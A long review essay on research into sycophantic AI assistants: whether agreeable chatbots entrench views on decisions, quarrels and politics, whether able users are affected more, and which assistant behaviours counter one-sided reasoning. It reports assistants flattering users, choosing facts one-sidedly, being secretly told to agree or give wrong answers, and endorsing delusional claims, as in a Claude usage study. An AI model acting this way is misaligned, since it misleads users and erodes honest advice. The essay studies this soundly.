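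Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that got no advice. In the live-chat experiment, people rated how much they were in the right at about 4.2 after talking to the critical chatbot and about 5.2 after talking to the affirming one, but we don't know what rating they would have given without talking to either. The researchers considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

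In the political experiments, people who had talked about pets ended up about halfway between the agreeable and disagreeable groups. If the same is true for personal quarrels, a rough estimate is that the affirming chatbot raised people's sense of being in the right by about half a point.

It's also unclear who was mistaken about the real disputes. In the imagined disputes, a crowd of outsiders had judged the user to be at fault, so users who felt more in the right were more mistaken by that standard. But some of the people who recalled a real conflict had presumably behaved well, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe.

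Cheng and colleagues checked whether the effects depended on demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. The effects were stronger among people with positive attitudes to AI in the first experiment, and among people who saw the adviser as more objective in the second. Reasoning ability is not among the traits they name.

### Decisions with and without advice

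Conlon and Schwardmann tested the second premise more directly, because their participants made some of their decisions alone. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks. A few tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating someone's tax bill from a table of rates. Most were matters of judgement or preference, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation.

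Participants first said which way they were leaning. Those who then talked to the assistant did so for about three minutes, starting with a ready-made message that mentioned their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration suited the user. In all 30 tasks, it was on average more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

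Yet the assistant drew people away from their initial leanings. When people decided alone, those who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts.

One of the conversations shows how this could happen. The participant was leaning towards signing up for many paid counting jobs, and the assistant agreed that more jobs would mean more money. When the participant asked for details, the assistant estimated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and warned that they might drag. The participant signed up for ten. The assistant was friendly throughout and praised the idea of treating the work as a game, but it also gave the participant an estimate they hadn't had.

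Another version of the assistant had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The next table compares the two versions. Except in the first row, the figures are changes relative to deciding alone, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
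| Share of considerations that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22* | −0.03 |
| Gap in their confidence about which direction was right | −0.07* | +0.12* |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12* | −0.10* |
| Certainty about the final choice on other tasks | +0.13* | +0.20* |

Even the more sycophantic assistant did not push people's choices further apart. Given the margin of error, it could have widened the gap by at most about 0.04 standard deviations. But it made people more confident that their initial leaning was right. This is the experiment's clearest sign of entrenchment, and the researchers would have missed it if they had measured only choices.

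Two results were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. These were the more sycophantic assistant's reduction in errors, which shrank to 0.04, and the ordinary assistant's small effect on the confidence gap. The ordinary assistant's effects on choices and errors barely changed.

The ordinary assistant's effect on choices was consistent across tasks. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these changes were at least marginally significant. The gap grew by a marginally significant amount in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance could easily produce one such result.

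The researchers also asked 249 experts, in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the outcome. While 84.7 per cent correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic, 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic assistant to push people further apart. Only 10 per cent predicted that it would bring people together as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann say their survey may have encouraged this mistake, because it asked about sycophancy first.

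A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors did shrink. But someone who hates risk and someone who enjoys it should put different amounts into a stock fund, and an assistant that nudges both towards the middle may leave each with a worse choice. The average also doesn't show whether some people moved the other way. People on each side moved back towards the middle by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, which could mean that everyone moved by 0.11, or that nine in ten moved back by 0.2 and the tenth moved 0.7 further out.

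### Facts or flattery

Agreeable assistants praise or endorse the user's view and also supply material that supports it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots built on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some chatbots agreed with the user and others disagreed. Within each type, some provided facts about the topic, while the rest only validated or challenged what the user thought.

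When the chatbots provided facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. When the chatbots provided no facts, the two groups did not differ. The researchers concluded that people's attitudes changed because of the one-sided facts, and that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

The results for the 30 decisions are similar. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of the conversations and found that the share of supporting considerations was the best predictor of people's final views, while flattery was the weakest. This evidence is only correlational, because what the assistant wrote depended partly on what the user had written. But it fits the results of the number-sequence game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where the choice of examples probably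 did more harm than praise did. So a developer could remove every compliment from an assistant's replies and leave most of the effect on beliefs intact.

Personal quarrels are different because the assistant knows only what the user has told it about them. It can still leave things out, and Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Agreement may also be more persuasive in a quarrel. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her brother's wedding, "you did nothing wrong" answers her question, and if she thinks the assistant is a fair judge, she has a reason to believe it.

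It is still unclear why people didn't lean further in the 30 decisions, given that 62 per cent of the considerations supported their leanings. The researchers found no sign that opposing considerations carried more weight because they were fresher. Supporting considerations seemed to matter at least as much.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose the analyst at the transport ministry has learned from experience that about six in ten of an assistant's arguments will support whatever she seems to favour. If she mentions that she favours the congestion charge and six of the ten arguments in the reply support it, she learns nothing from the balance. Five would be mild evidence against the charge, and eight would look like unusually strong evidence for it. She can therefore still learn from an assistant that flatters her as much as she expects.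 But an assistant with secret instructions to be more supportive will give her eight even when the case is weak, and she will be misled.

This would explain why extra sycophancy cancelled the assistant's moderating effect. It also fits the finding that the ordinary assistant reduced the gap between opposite sides by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least once a week, and by 0.10 among those who used it less. Frequent users may be better at discounting flattery. But they also found the conversations considerably more useful, so perhaps they just trusted the assistant more and took more notice of everything it told them, including the unwelcome parts.

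### What people notice and what they prefer

The political experiments cast doubt on the idea that people discount flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Someone who thinks a source is unbiased has no reason to discount what it says. People may find it easier to discount flattery when deciding how many counting jobs to do than when discussing abortion.

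The disagreeable chatbots made participants less extreme and less certain, even though they were seen as biased. But being seen as biased may stop people from using them. Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them, which matters for anyone who designs assistants to challenge users.

People made a similar mistake about their quarrels, often describing affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Compared with people who had received criticism, they also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

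In the decision experiment, by contrast, people rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 points for enjoyment. This is compatible with the other two projects, in which people preferred agreement to criticism. The decision experiment compared an assistant that was already agreeable with one that was more so, and the ordinary amount of agreement may have been enough for people.

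If so, developers have little commercial reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic. The market looks consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. All of them gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, though none was as one-sided as the version with the extra instruction. The researchers found no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

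### Reconciling the results

Two of the three projects compared an ordinary assistant with no relevant advice, and neither found that the assistant entrenched people's views. Attitudes to gun control did not become significantly more extreme in one project, and choices became less extreme in the other. So the best evidence so far is against premise 2 when the assistant is an ordinary one and people merely mention which way they lean.

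Assistants instructed to agree made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. They had no such effect on the 30 decisions, but they raised people's confidence in their initial leanings, which is the measure closest to the certainty that Rathje and colleagues asked about. Opinions may also be easier to shift than choices. Someone can move from "agree" to "strongly agree" about gun control without losing anything, whereas putting another $200 into a stock fund has consequences that are easy to imagine.

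The three projects also differed in how much people cared which answer was right. In the decision experiment, participants had formed their leanings about the number of counting jobs only moments earlier, and most had no reason to want them to be right. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether assistants entrench beliefs in general, but a weak test of whether they strengthen motivated reasoning. People have much stronger reasons to prefer one answer when the subject is gun control or a family quarrel.

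Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities. Their data contain a faint hint of this. When the analysis used people's certainty instead of their choices on yes-or-no tasks, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.16 standard deviations on tasks with no moral element and by 0.07 on moral tasks. Neither the narrowing on moral tasks nor the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

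If the analyst tells an ordinary assistant that she favours the congestion charge and asks what it thinks, her situation resembles the decision experiment, and the reply may well moderate her view. In that experiment, 86 per cent of conversations started with an unedited ready-made message that stated a leaning without asking for support. If she instead asks for the ten best arguments in favour, she is giving the assistant much the same instruction that the researchers gave their agreeable chatbots, so the results for ordinary assistants are little reassurance.

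The analyst has one advantage over people in the political experiments because she wrote the instruction herself. They didn't know that their chatbot had instructions to agree with them, and they thought it was unbiased. None of the three projects tested whether people who ask for one side of a case discount it enough, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence on premise 2.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

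The experiments tested brief conversations, but real ones can go on for weeks. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). If so, short experiments will underestimate its effects.

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, without reading any directly. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs.

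They found severe potential of this kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to grand spiritual identities, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". Related problems, such as leaving moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant, were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

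Journalists and researchers who start from known cases naturally report much worse outcomes. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of users who were already delusional. Such an analysis can show what happens in the worst conversations but not how common they are.

The Claude study mostly measured the potential effects of conversations, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users went on to believe. They found some apparent harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them. Others sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even in these cases, nobody can tell what the same people would have done without an assistant.

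The low rate is also poor evidence about the milder entrenchment that would concern the analyst. An accurate answer that left out a few unfavourable studies would hardly count as a severe distortion of reality, even if the classifier could detect the omission.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, much as people in the experiments preferred affirming chatbots to critical ones. Such conversations became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. That increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know whether the models were responsible. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal problems.

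## Are highly able users affected more than others?

Agreeable assistants can entrench beliefs about politics and family quarrels. The third premise of the amplification claim is that they do so most in able people, but the main experiments on these assistants provide little evidence on this. Cheng and colleagues did not name reasoning ability among the traits they checked, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared people by how they used AI. Most of the evidence on ability comes from experiments in which people solved puzzles with an assistant or argued with one about conspiracy theories.

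### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who worries about how chatbots affect highly able users may think that these users change their views more than others do, that they change them no more but end up more extreme, or that they change them no more but do more harm when they are wrong because other people rely on them.

Suppose the analyst at the transport ministry and her less skilled colleague rate their confidence in the congestion charge from 0 to 100, where 50 means undecided. Both then talk to an agreeable assistant.

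| | Colleague | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 60 | 70 |
| Afterwards, if able users shift more | 65 | 80 |
| Afterwards, if everyone shifts equally | 65 | 75 |

If everyone shifts equally, the analyst still ends up more extreme because she was 10 points ahead before using the assistant. Only a larger shift by the analyst would support the amplification claim. A survey of people who already use assistants couldn't distinguish these cases, because the able user is more extreme in both. This is a practical problem, since Cefala and colleagues found that more able people already held stronger opinions about science.

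Measuring changes in confidence in percentage points can also mislead. If a reply doubles the odds for someone who is 60 per cent confident, their confidence rises to 75 per cent. If it doubles the odds for someone who is 80 per cent confident, theirs rises to about 89 per cent. Both have responded equally to the evidence, but the first has moved 15 points and the second 9. If able people start out more confident, a comparison in points could make them look less affected than they are.

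The claim about harm depends more on the analyst's job than on her intelligence. If forty people act on her memo and nobody acts on her colleague's opinion, a small error in her memo could matter more than a large error in his opinion. This would be true even if premise 3 were false, and it would be equally true of an influential person of average ability. The claim is a good reason to care how senior professionals use assistants, but no experiment on belief change could confirm or refute it.

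### What each theory of skill predicts

An assistant could replace a user's skill at finding arguments, multiply it, or give the user more material in which to spot mistakes. Each possibility predicts a different effect on highly able users compared with others.

In the earlier example, the analyst can think of six arguments for the charge unaided and her colleague can think of two. Suppose both would be undecided without these arguments, each argument multiplies their odds by 1.2, and any confidence above 50 per cent is unjustified because the other side has equally good arguments.

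| | Colleague | Analyst | Analyst's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2 arguments, 59% | 6 arguments, 75% | 16 points |
| Assistant replaces skill | 10 arguments, 86% | 10 arguments, 86% | none |
| Assistant multiplies skill | 5 arguments, 71% | 15 arguments, 94% | 23 points |
| Skill exposes errors | 10 arguments, 86% | 8 arguments, 81% | −5 points |

If the assistant replaces skill, both end up with the same list of ten, so his confidence rises by 27 points and hers by only 11.

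If the assistant helps skilled users more, the analyst finds nine new convincing arguments because she makes better requests and selects more strictly, while her colleague finds three with his one vague request. Her confidence then rises more than his, as the amplification claim requires.

In the last row, both get the list of ten again, but two of the four arguments that are new to the analyst contain mistakes. She notices the mistakes and drops those two arguments, but he doesn't. She started out more confident than he did but ends up less confident.

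Replacement and error-spotting both imply that able users are affected less. If the assistant replaces the user's own skill, this holds however good its arguments are. But if able users are affected less because they spot errors, the analyst is protected only when there are errors to find. An accurate but one-sided list would give her nothing to reject, and in the model by Chandra and colleagues, an accurate but one-sided chatbot misled even users who suspected it of flattery.

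All three processes could operate in the same person. If an experiment found no average difference between able and less able users, two large effects might be cancelling each other out.

### Ability and wrong answers

The best evidence that ability protects people comes from puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven cognitive reflection problems. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

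People working alone solved 46 per cent of the problems. Those with an assistant solved 71 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 32 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly. When they consulted it and got a wrong answer, they accepted that answer about four times in five. They were also 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

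More intelligent people were less affected by the assistant's errors. Among people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, the odds of accepting it fell by about three quarters for each standard deviation of fluid intelligence. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 1,372 people, the odds of solving a problem were 16 times higher when the assistant was set to give correct answers than when it was set to give wrong ones. That ratio shrank by about 31 per cent for each standard deviation of intelligence.

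These puzzles resemble sycophancy because the assistant gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of first, and so often endorsed a mistake they were already inclined to make. More able people rejected that answer more often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ability made people better at defending their first thoughts.

However, intelligent people can often solve such a puzzle themselves, and someone who knows the answer needs no special skill to reject a wrong one. The analyst can't work out whether a congestion charge will succeed the way she can work out the price of a pen. People solving the puzzles also had no reason to prefer one answer over another.

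Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose questions that people could not easily answer alone. Each of their 192 participants answered four, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They said how likely their answer was to be right, questioned an assistant built on GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

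On average, people raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 53 to 81 per cent. Their final answers were right 71 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 75 per cent they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer.

More numerate people were more accurate, but numeracy accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.25). Neither numeracy nor cognitive reflection predicted how far people moved towards the model's answer.

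This may be compatible with the puzzle results, despite the apparent conflict. Recchia and colleagues tested whether numerate people moved more or less than others overall, not whether they were more selective about which advice they accepted. Someone who accepts more good advice and less bad advice can move as much on average as someone who half-believes everything. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, intelligence did not predict whether people followed the assistant either, but that analysis appears to have combined good and bad advice. Their first experiment separated the two and found a large difference.

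What people read before the conversation mattered more than their numeracy. Recchia and colleagues first gave half of the participants two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better, because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time and they also doubted some of its correct answers more. The probabilities they gave were also worse, with a Brier score (the average squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others.

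GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its replies revealed its errors more than those of current models probably would. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people elicited contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer. If newer models contradict themselves less, skilled questioners have fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

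How much people enjoy thinking may matter as well as their ability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an assistant. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48 per cent of the time when they weren't told whether their answers were right. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

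Spotting a wrong answer is also different from spotting an assistant that takes the user's side. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and half of them noticed no difference. Neither experience with chatbots nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed. The study was too small to detect anything but a very strong relationship, but it provides no evidence that expertise helps people notice flattery.

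### When the assistant argues against the user

The original worry is more about political and similar beliefs than about puzzles. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an assistant argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. The conversations weakened the belief on average, and the researchers checked whether this effect varied with people's traits. Their estimates are in points on a 100-point scale of belief, and a positive number means the assistant changed people's minds more.

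| Trait | Change in the assistant's effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Education, per standard deviation | −2.6 | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Actively open-minded thinking, per standard deviation | +3.7 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
| Trust in AI, per point on a seven-point scale | +2.1 | 1.3 to 3.0 |

Educated people may have been slightly harder to persuade, but the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056) and was one of several the researchers examined. In a separate analysis, the data were at least three times more likely if education made no difference than if it did. Everyone in the sample believed a conspiracy theory, so the educated participants were probably not typical of educated people.

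The result for open-minded thinking comes from an earlier experiment with 623 people, who filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after their conversation. Changing their minds might have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded, but this is less likely because those who had discussed their conspiracy theory scored about the same as those who had discussed something else. Contrary to what one would expect, an exploratory analysis in *Search or Chat?* (2026) found that people low in intellectual humility reasoned more critically about debated topics than people high in it.

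None of this tests entrenchment, because the assistant always argued against the user's view. If educated people really are harder to persuade, the data fit two explanations. They may be harder to persuade in any direction, in which case an agreeable assistant would entrench them less than other users. Or they may resist unwelcome arguments but readily accept welcome ones, and an agreeable assistant would entrench them more.

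The same uncertainty applies to open-minded people. They changed their beliefs more than others did when the assistant gave them evidence against those beliefs. If they give more weight to all evidence, they might also strengthen their beliefs more when an assistant gives them only supporting evidence. Open-mindedness would protect them only if it also made them ask what evidence was missing.

Of the three, trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of how much an assistant influences someone. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people to estimate its effect. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to accept its wrong answers. They compared people's odds of answering correctly when the assistant was right with their odds when it was wrong. In their combined data, the ratio between the two nearly tripled with each standard deviation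 increase in trust, and changed considerably less with intelligence. Trust is therefore probably a better guide than intelligence to which users an assistant will influence most.

### Knowing how well one has done

Evidence about how people judge their own work is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that ability protects them. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school entrance exam with ChatGPT's help. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that participants scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than earlier test-takers without help, but thought they had scored about 17.

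A second experiment with 452 people included a group working without ChatGPT and offered a bonus for correctly guessing one's own score. In the group without ChatGPT, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, which is the usual pattern. Among people using ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts, and the bonus didn't make their guesses more accurate.

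This could mean that assistants most impair able people's judgment of their own performance. Suppose that, working alone, weak performers overestimate their score by six points and strong performers estimate theirs correctly. If both groups overestimate by four points when they use an assistant, weak performers judge themselves more accurately than before and strong performers much less accurately. The amplification claim would then be true of confidence in one's own answers, even though able people would be no more overconfident than anyone else.

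But "strong performers" here are people who scored well with ChatGPT's help. They may not have scored well without it, since some will have been lucky enough to follow ChatGPT when it was right. A proper test would measure ability beforehand. Judging by the chat logs, few participants seem to have used whatever skill they had, because most pasted in the question and accepted the reply. This is evidence against the theory that assistants amplify users' existing skill, at least on tasks that people don't care much about.

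People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. However, these ratings may partly reflect a general tendency to think well of oneself. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI and self-monitoring skills did not predict how well they managed an assistant or how well they performed. Knowledge may help more in the form of a specific warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a brief warning in two studies with 3,208 people in total and found that it helped protect them against persuasion.

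Not every study finds that AI distorts self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 points, and those who had used AI by 0.53. The differences between the study's groups were not significant. Overconfidence may therefore depend on the task, or on whether people are judging answers that an assistant has just helped them produce.

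People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33 per cent of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. An analyst who believes she consults an assistant only when she needs to could easily be wrong.

### A decisive test

Ability seems to protect people from an assistant's mistakes on puzzles, where nobody wanted any particular answer to be true. To test whether this also holds for motivated reasoning, researchers would need to vary the users' ability, the type of assistant, and whether the assistant's evidence supports what users want to believe, all in a single experiment.

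To test whether highly able users are affected more, researchers would first measure participants' fluid intelligence, numeracy, open-minded thinking and trust in AI. The sample would need to cover the full range of ability, which online samples often don't. For example, 59 per cent of the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a college degree, compared with 34 per cent of American adults. The researchers would also ask participants separately what they believed and what they hoped was true.

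Next, they would randomly assign each person to one of three assistants: one that discusses an unrelated topic, such as pets, an ordinary assistant, or one that uses only true facts but selects them to support one side. Participants could rate the assistants afterwards to confirm that the assistants' styles were noticeably different. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is sensitive enough for this, since its ratings of more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations.

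Each participant would discuss four factual questions with known answers, and the one-sided assistant would always argue for the wrong answer. That answer would suit the participant's politics on two questions and conflict with them on the other two. If the amplification claim is right, the assistant would raise confidence in the politically convenient wrong answers more among highly able people than among others. If it raised able people's confidence in the inconvenient wrong answers by just as much, they would simply be easier to persuade, and motivated reasoning would not explain the effect.

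Participants would have to write their own messages because, under the theory that assistants multiply skill, the effect depends on how people ask. An extra group could read other people's conversations. If able people were more entrenched only when they wrote the messages themselves, the cause would be better prompting.

How many people would this take? In the simplest case, with one assistant group and one control group of equal size, the total is approximately

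N = 31.4 × σ² ÷ b₃²

Here b₃ is the extra entrenchment for each standard deviation of ability, and σ² is the variation in final beliefs that the other measurements can't explain. The constant 31.4 is chosen to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Suppose the one-sided assistant raises the confidence of an average person by 0.2 standard deviations. A worrying degree of amplification might be 0.3 for someone one standard deviation above average in ability and 0.1 for someone one below, so b₃ is 0.1. The calculation then goes as follows:

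- With σ² = 1, the experiment needs about 3,140 people.
- Measuring beliefs beforehand removes about half of the variation if earlier and later beliefs have a correlation of 0.7, which reduces the number to 1,600.
- Short ability tests are imprecise. If 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the number rises to about 2,290.
- Adding a third group of the same size brings it to about 3,400.

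Because everyone answers two questions of each kind, the same sample could also detect a difference of 0.1 in b₃ between congenial and uncongenial errors. If each person answered only one question, that comparison would require about four times as many people.

An experiment with 3,400 people is feasible, and not much larger than some that researchers have already run. But the required sample depends heavily on the assumed effect, and would quadruple to nearly 14,000 if b₃ were 0.05. Costello and colleagues based their estimate for education on 539 people. Confirming an effect of that size reliably would take about 1,160, even though their assistant changed beliefs by much more than the agreeable chatbots in political experiments did.

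With 3,400 people, the estimate of b₃ would have a margin of error of about 0.07. An estimate close to zero would therefore rule out amplification of the size assumed here, but not weaker amplification.

In ordinary life people choose their assistant, but experiments that assign assistants at random remove that choice. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot to check facts. Among liberals, 89 per cent chose the left-leaning one, while 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If able people choose differently from others, experiments with random assignment will miss part of the effect.

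Effects may also be smaller in everyday use than in short experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot argued against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. If an agreeable assistant's effect in ordinary use were equally small, and b₃ were half that size, a two-group study would need about 79,000 people to detect it. Only the companies that run popular assistants could easily recruit that many.

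## Assistant behaviours that could counteract one-sided reasoning

Developers can try to make assistants less one-sided without first knowing whether able users are affected most, because a remedy that helps the analyst at the transport ministry would probably help her less skilled colleague too. Kunda's account suggests four points where an assistant could step in. Someone who wants a particular answer tends to ask a leading question, gather material that supports the answer, look for faults mainly in material that doesn't, and stop once they have a respectable justification.

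### Supplying counterevidence

The simplest thing an assistant can do is tell the user what evidence counts against their belief, so that they don't have to look for it themselves. The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues are the most thorough test of this. They involved 2,193 American adults and were designed mainly to find out which parts of such a conversation change people's minds.

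Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it at 50 or more then talked to an assistant that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and a GPT-4 assistant, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

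| What the assistant did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argued against the theory with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| Did so in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Did so in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| Gave facts and counterarguments, with instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Argued with facts after participants had read that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
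| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the first. That assistant still told people the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking believers in a 9/11 plot to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

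The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so tone and length may still matter somewhat. The ban on facts also removed citations and precise wording, and any of the three could have contributed. But the result agrees with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts changed attitudes and validation alone did not. Facts seem to account for most of the assistant's effect, whether it is entrenching a belief or weakening it.

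The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, added a comparison group that talked to the assistant about something else. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory with the assistant and by 1.4 points in the comparison group. It fell by 11.8 points among people who instead received a single message tailored to their reasons. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect (margin of error 58 to 101 per cent). The single message's effect is encouraging for everyday use, because few people who ask for help with a memo want a long debate about it.

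The second experiment offers some evidence that facts also work on people who have a motive to resist them. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the comparison among people who said the theory was very important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a strong motivated-reasoning account of conspiracy beliefs. However, people don't always want their important beliefs to be true. Someone who thinks the government is poisoning the water may be relieved to hear that it isn't.

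To offer useful counterevidence, an assistant has to know which side is wrong, which is usually easy with conspiracy theories. When the assistant is mistaken, the same method spreads its mistake, as it did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. On a question like a congestion charge, where informed people disagree, an assistant can describe the opposing case but can't honestly present it as a refutation.

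The quality of the objection may matter as well. People who said earlier counterarguments were weak changed their minds less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation on that question. Having already heard many counterarguments made no detectable difference. An assistant that adds a routine "some people disagree" to every answer may therefore achieve very little.

### Arguing against the user

An assistant can act as a real opponent, who is harder to satisfy than Kunda's imagined dispassionate observer. This might backfire, because a person who has to defend an opinion for 15 minutes could become more attached to it.

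Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this with 527 American Democrats and Republicans and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The topics included postal voting and oil drilling. Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot argued the opposite. Others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A group of 58 people wrote essays for one side or the other without AI.

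People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own. They also warmed more towards people who disagreed with them, relative to people who agreed (0.21). Those who defended their view against the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who wrote an essay for their own side, though this comparison relies on very few essay writers.

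This is probably because people were influenced more by the chatbot's arguments than by their own. Those defending their own view read good arguments for the other side, while those attacking it read good arguments for what they already thought. For people defending their own view, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot acted as a debating opponent or looked for common ground, so an assistant that challenges users doesn't have to be combative.

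When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new topic, the gap in their feelings towards the two sides had widened again. The first conversation had also not changed their opinions on three issues it didn't cover. Moving towards the other side is also a doubtful measure of success, because it makes someone who was right to begin with less accurate.

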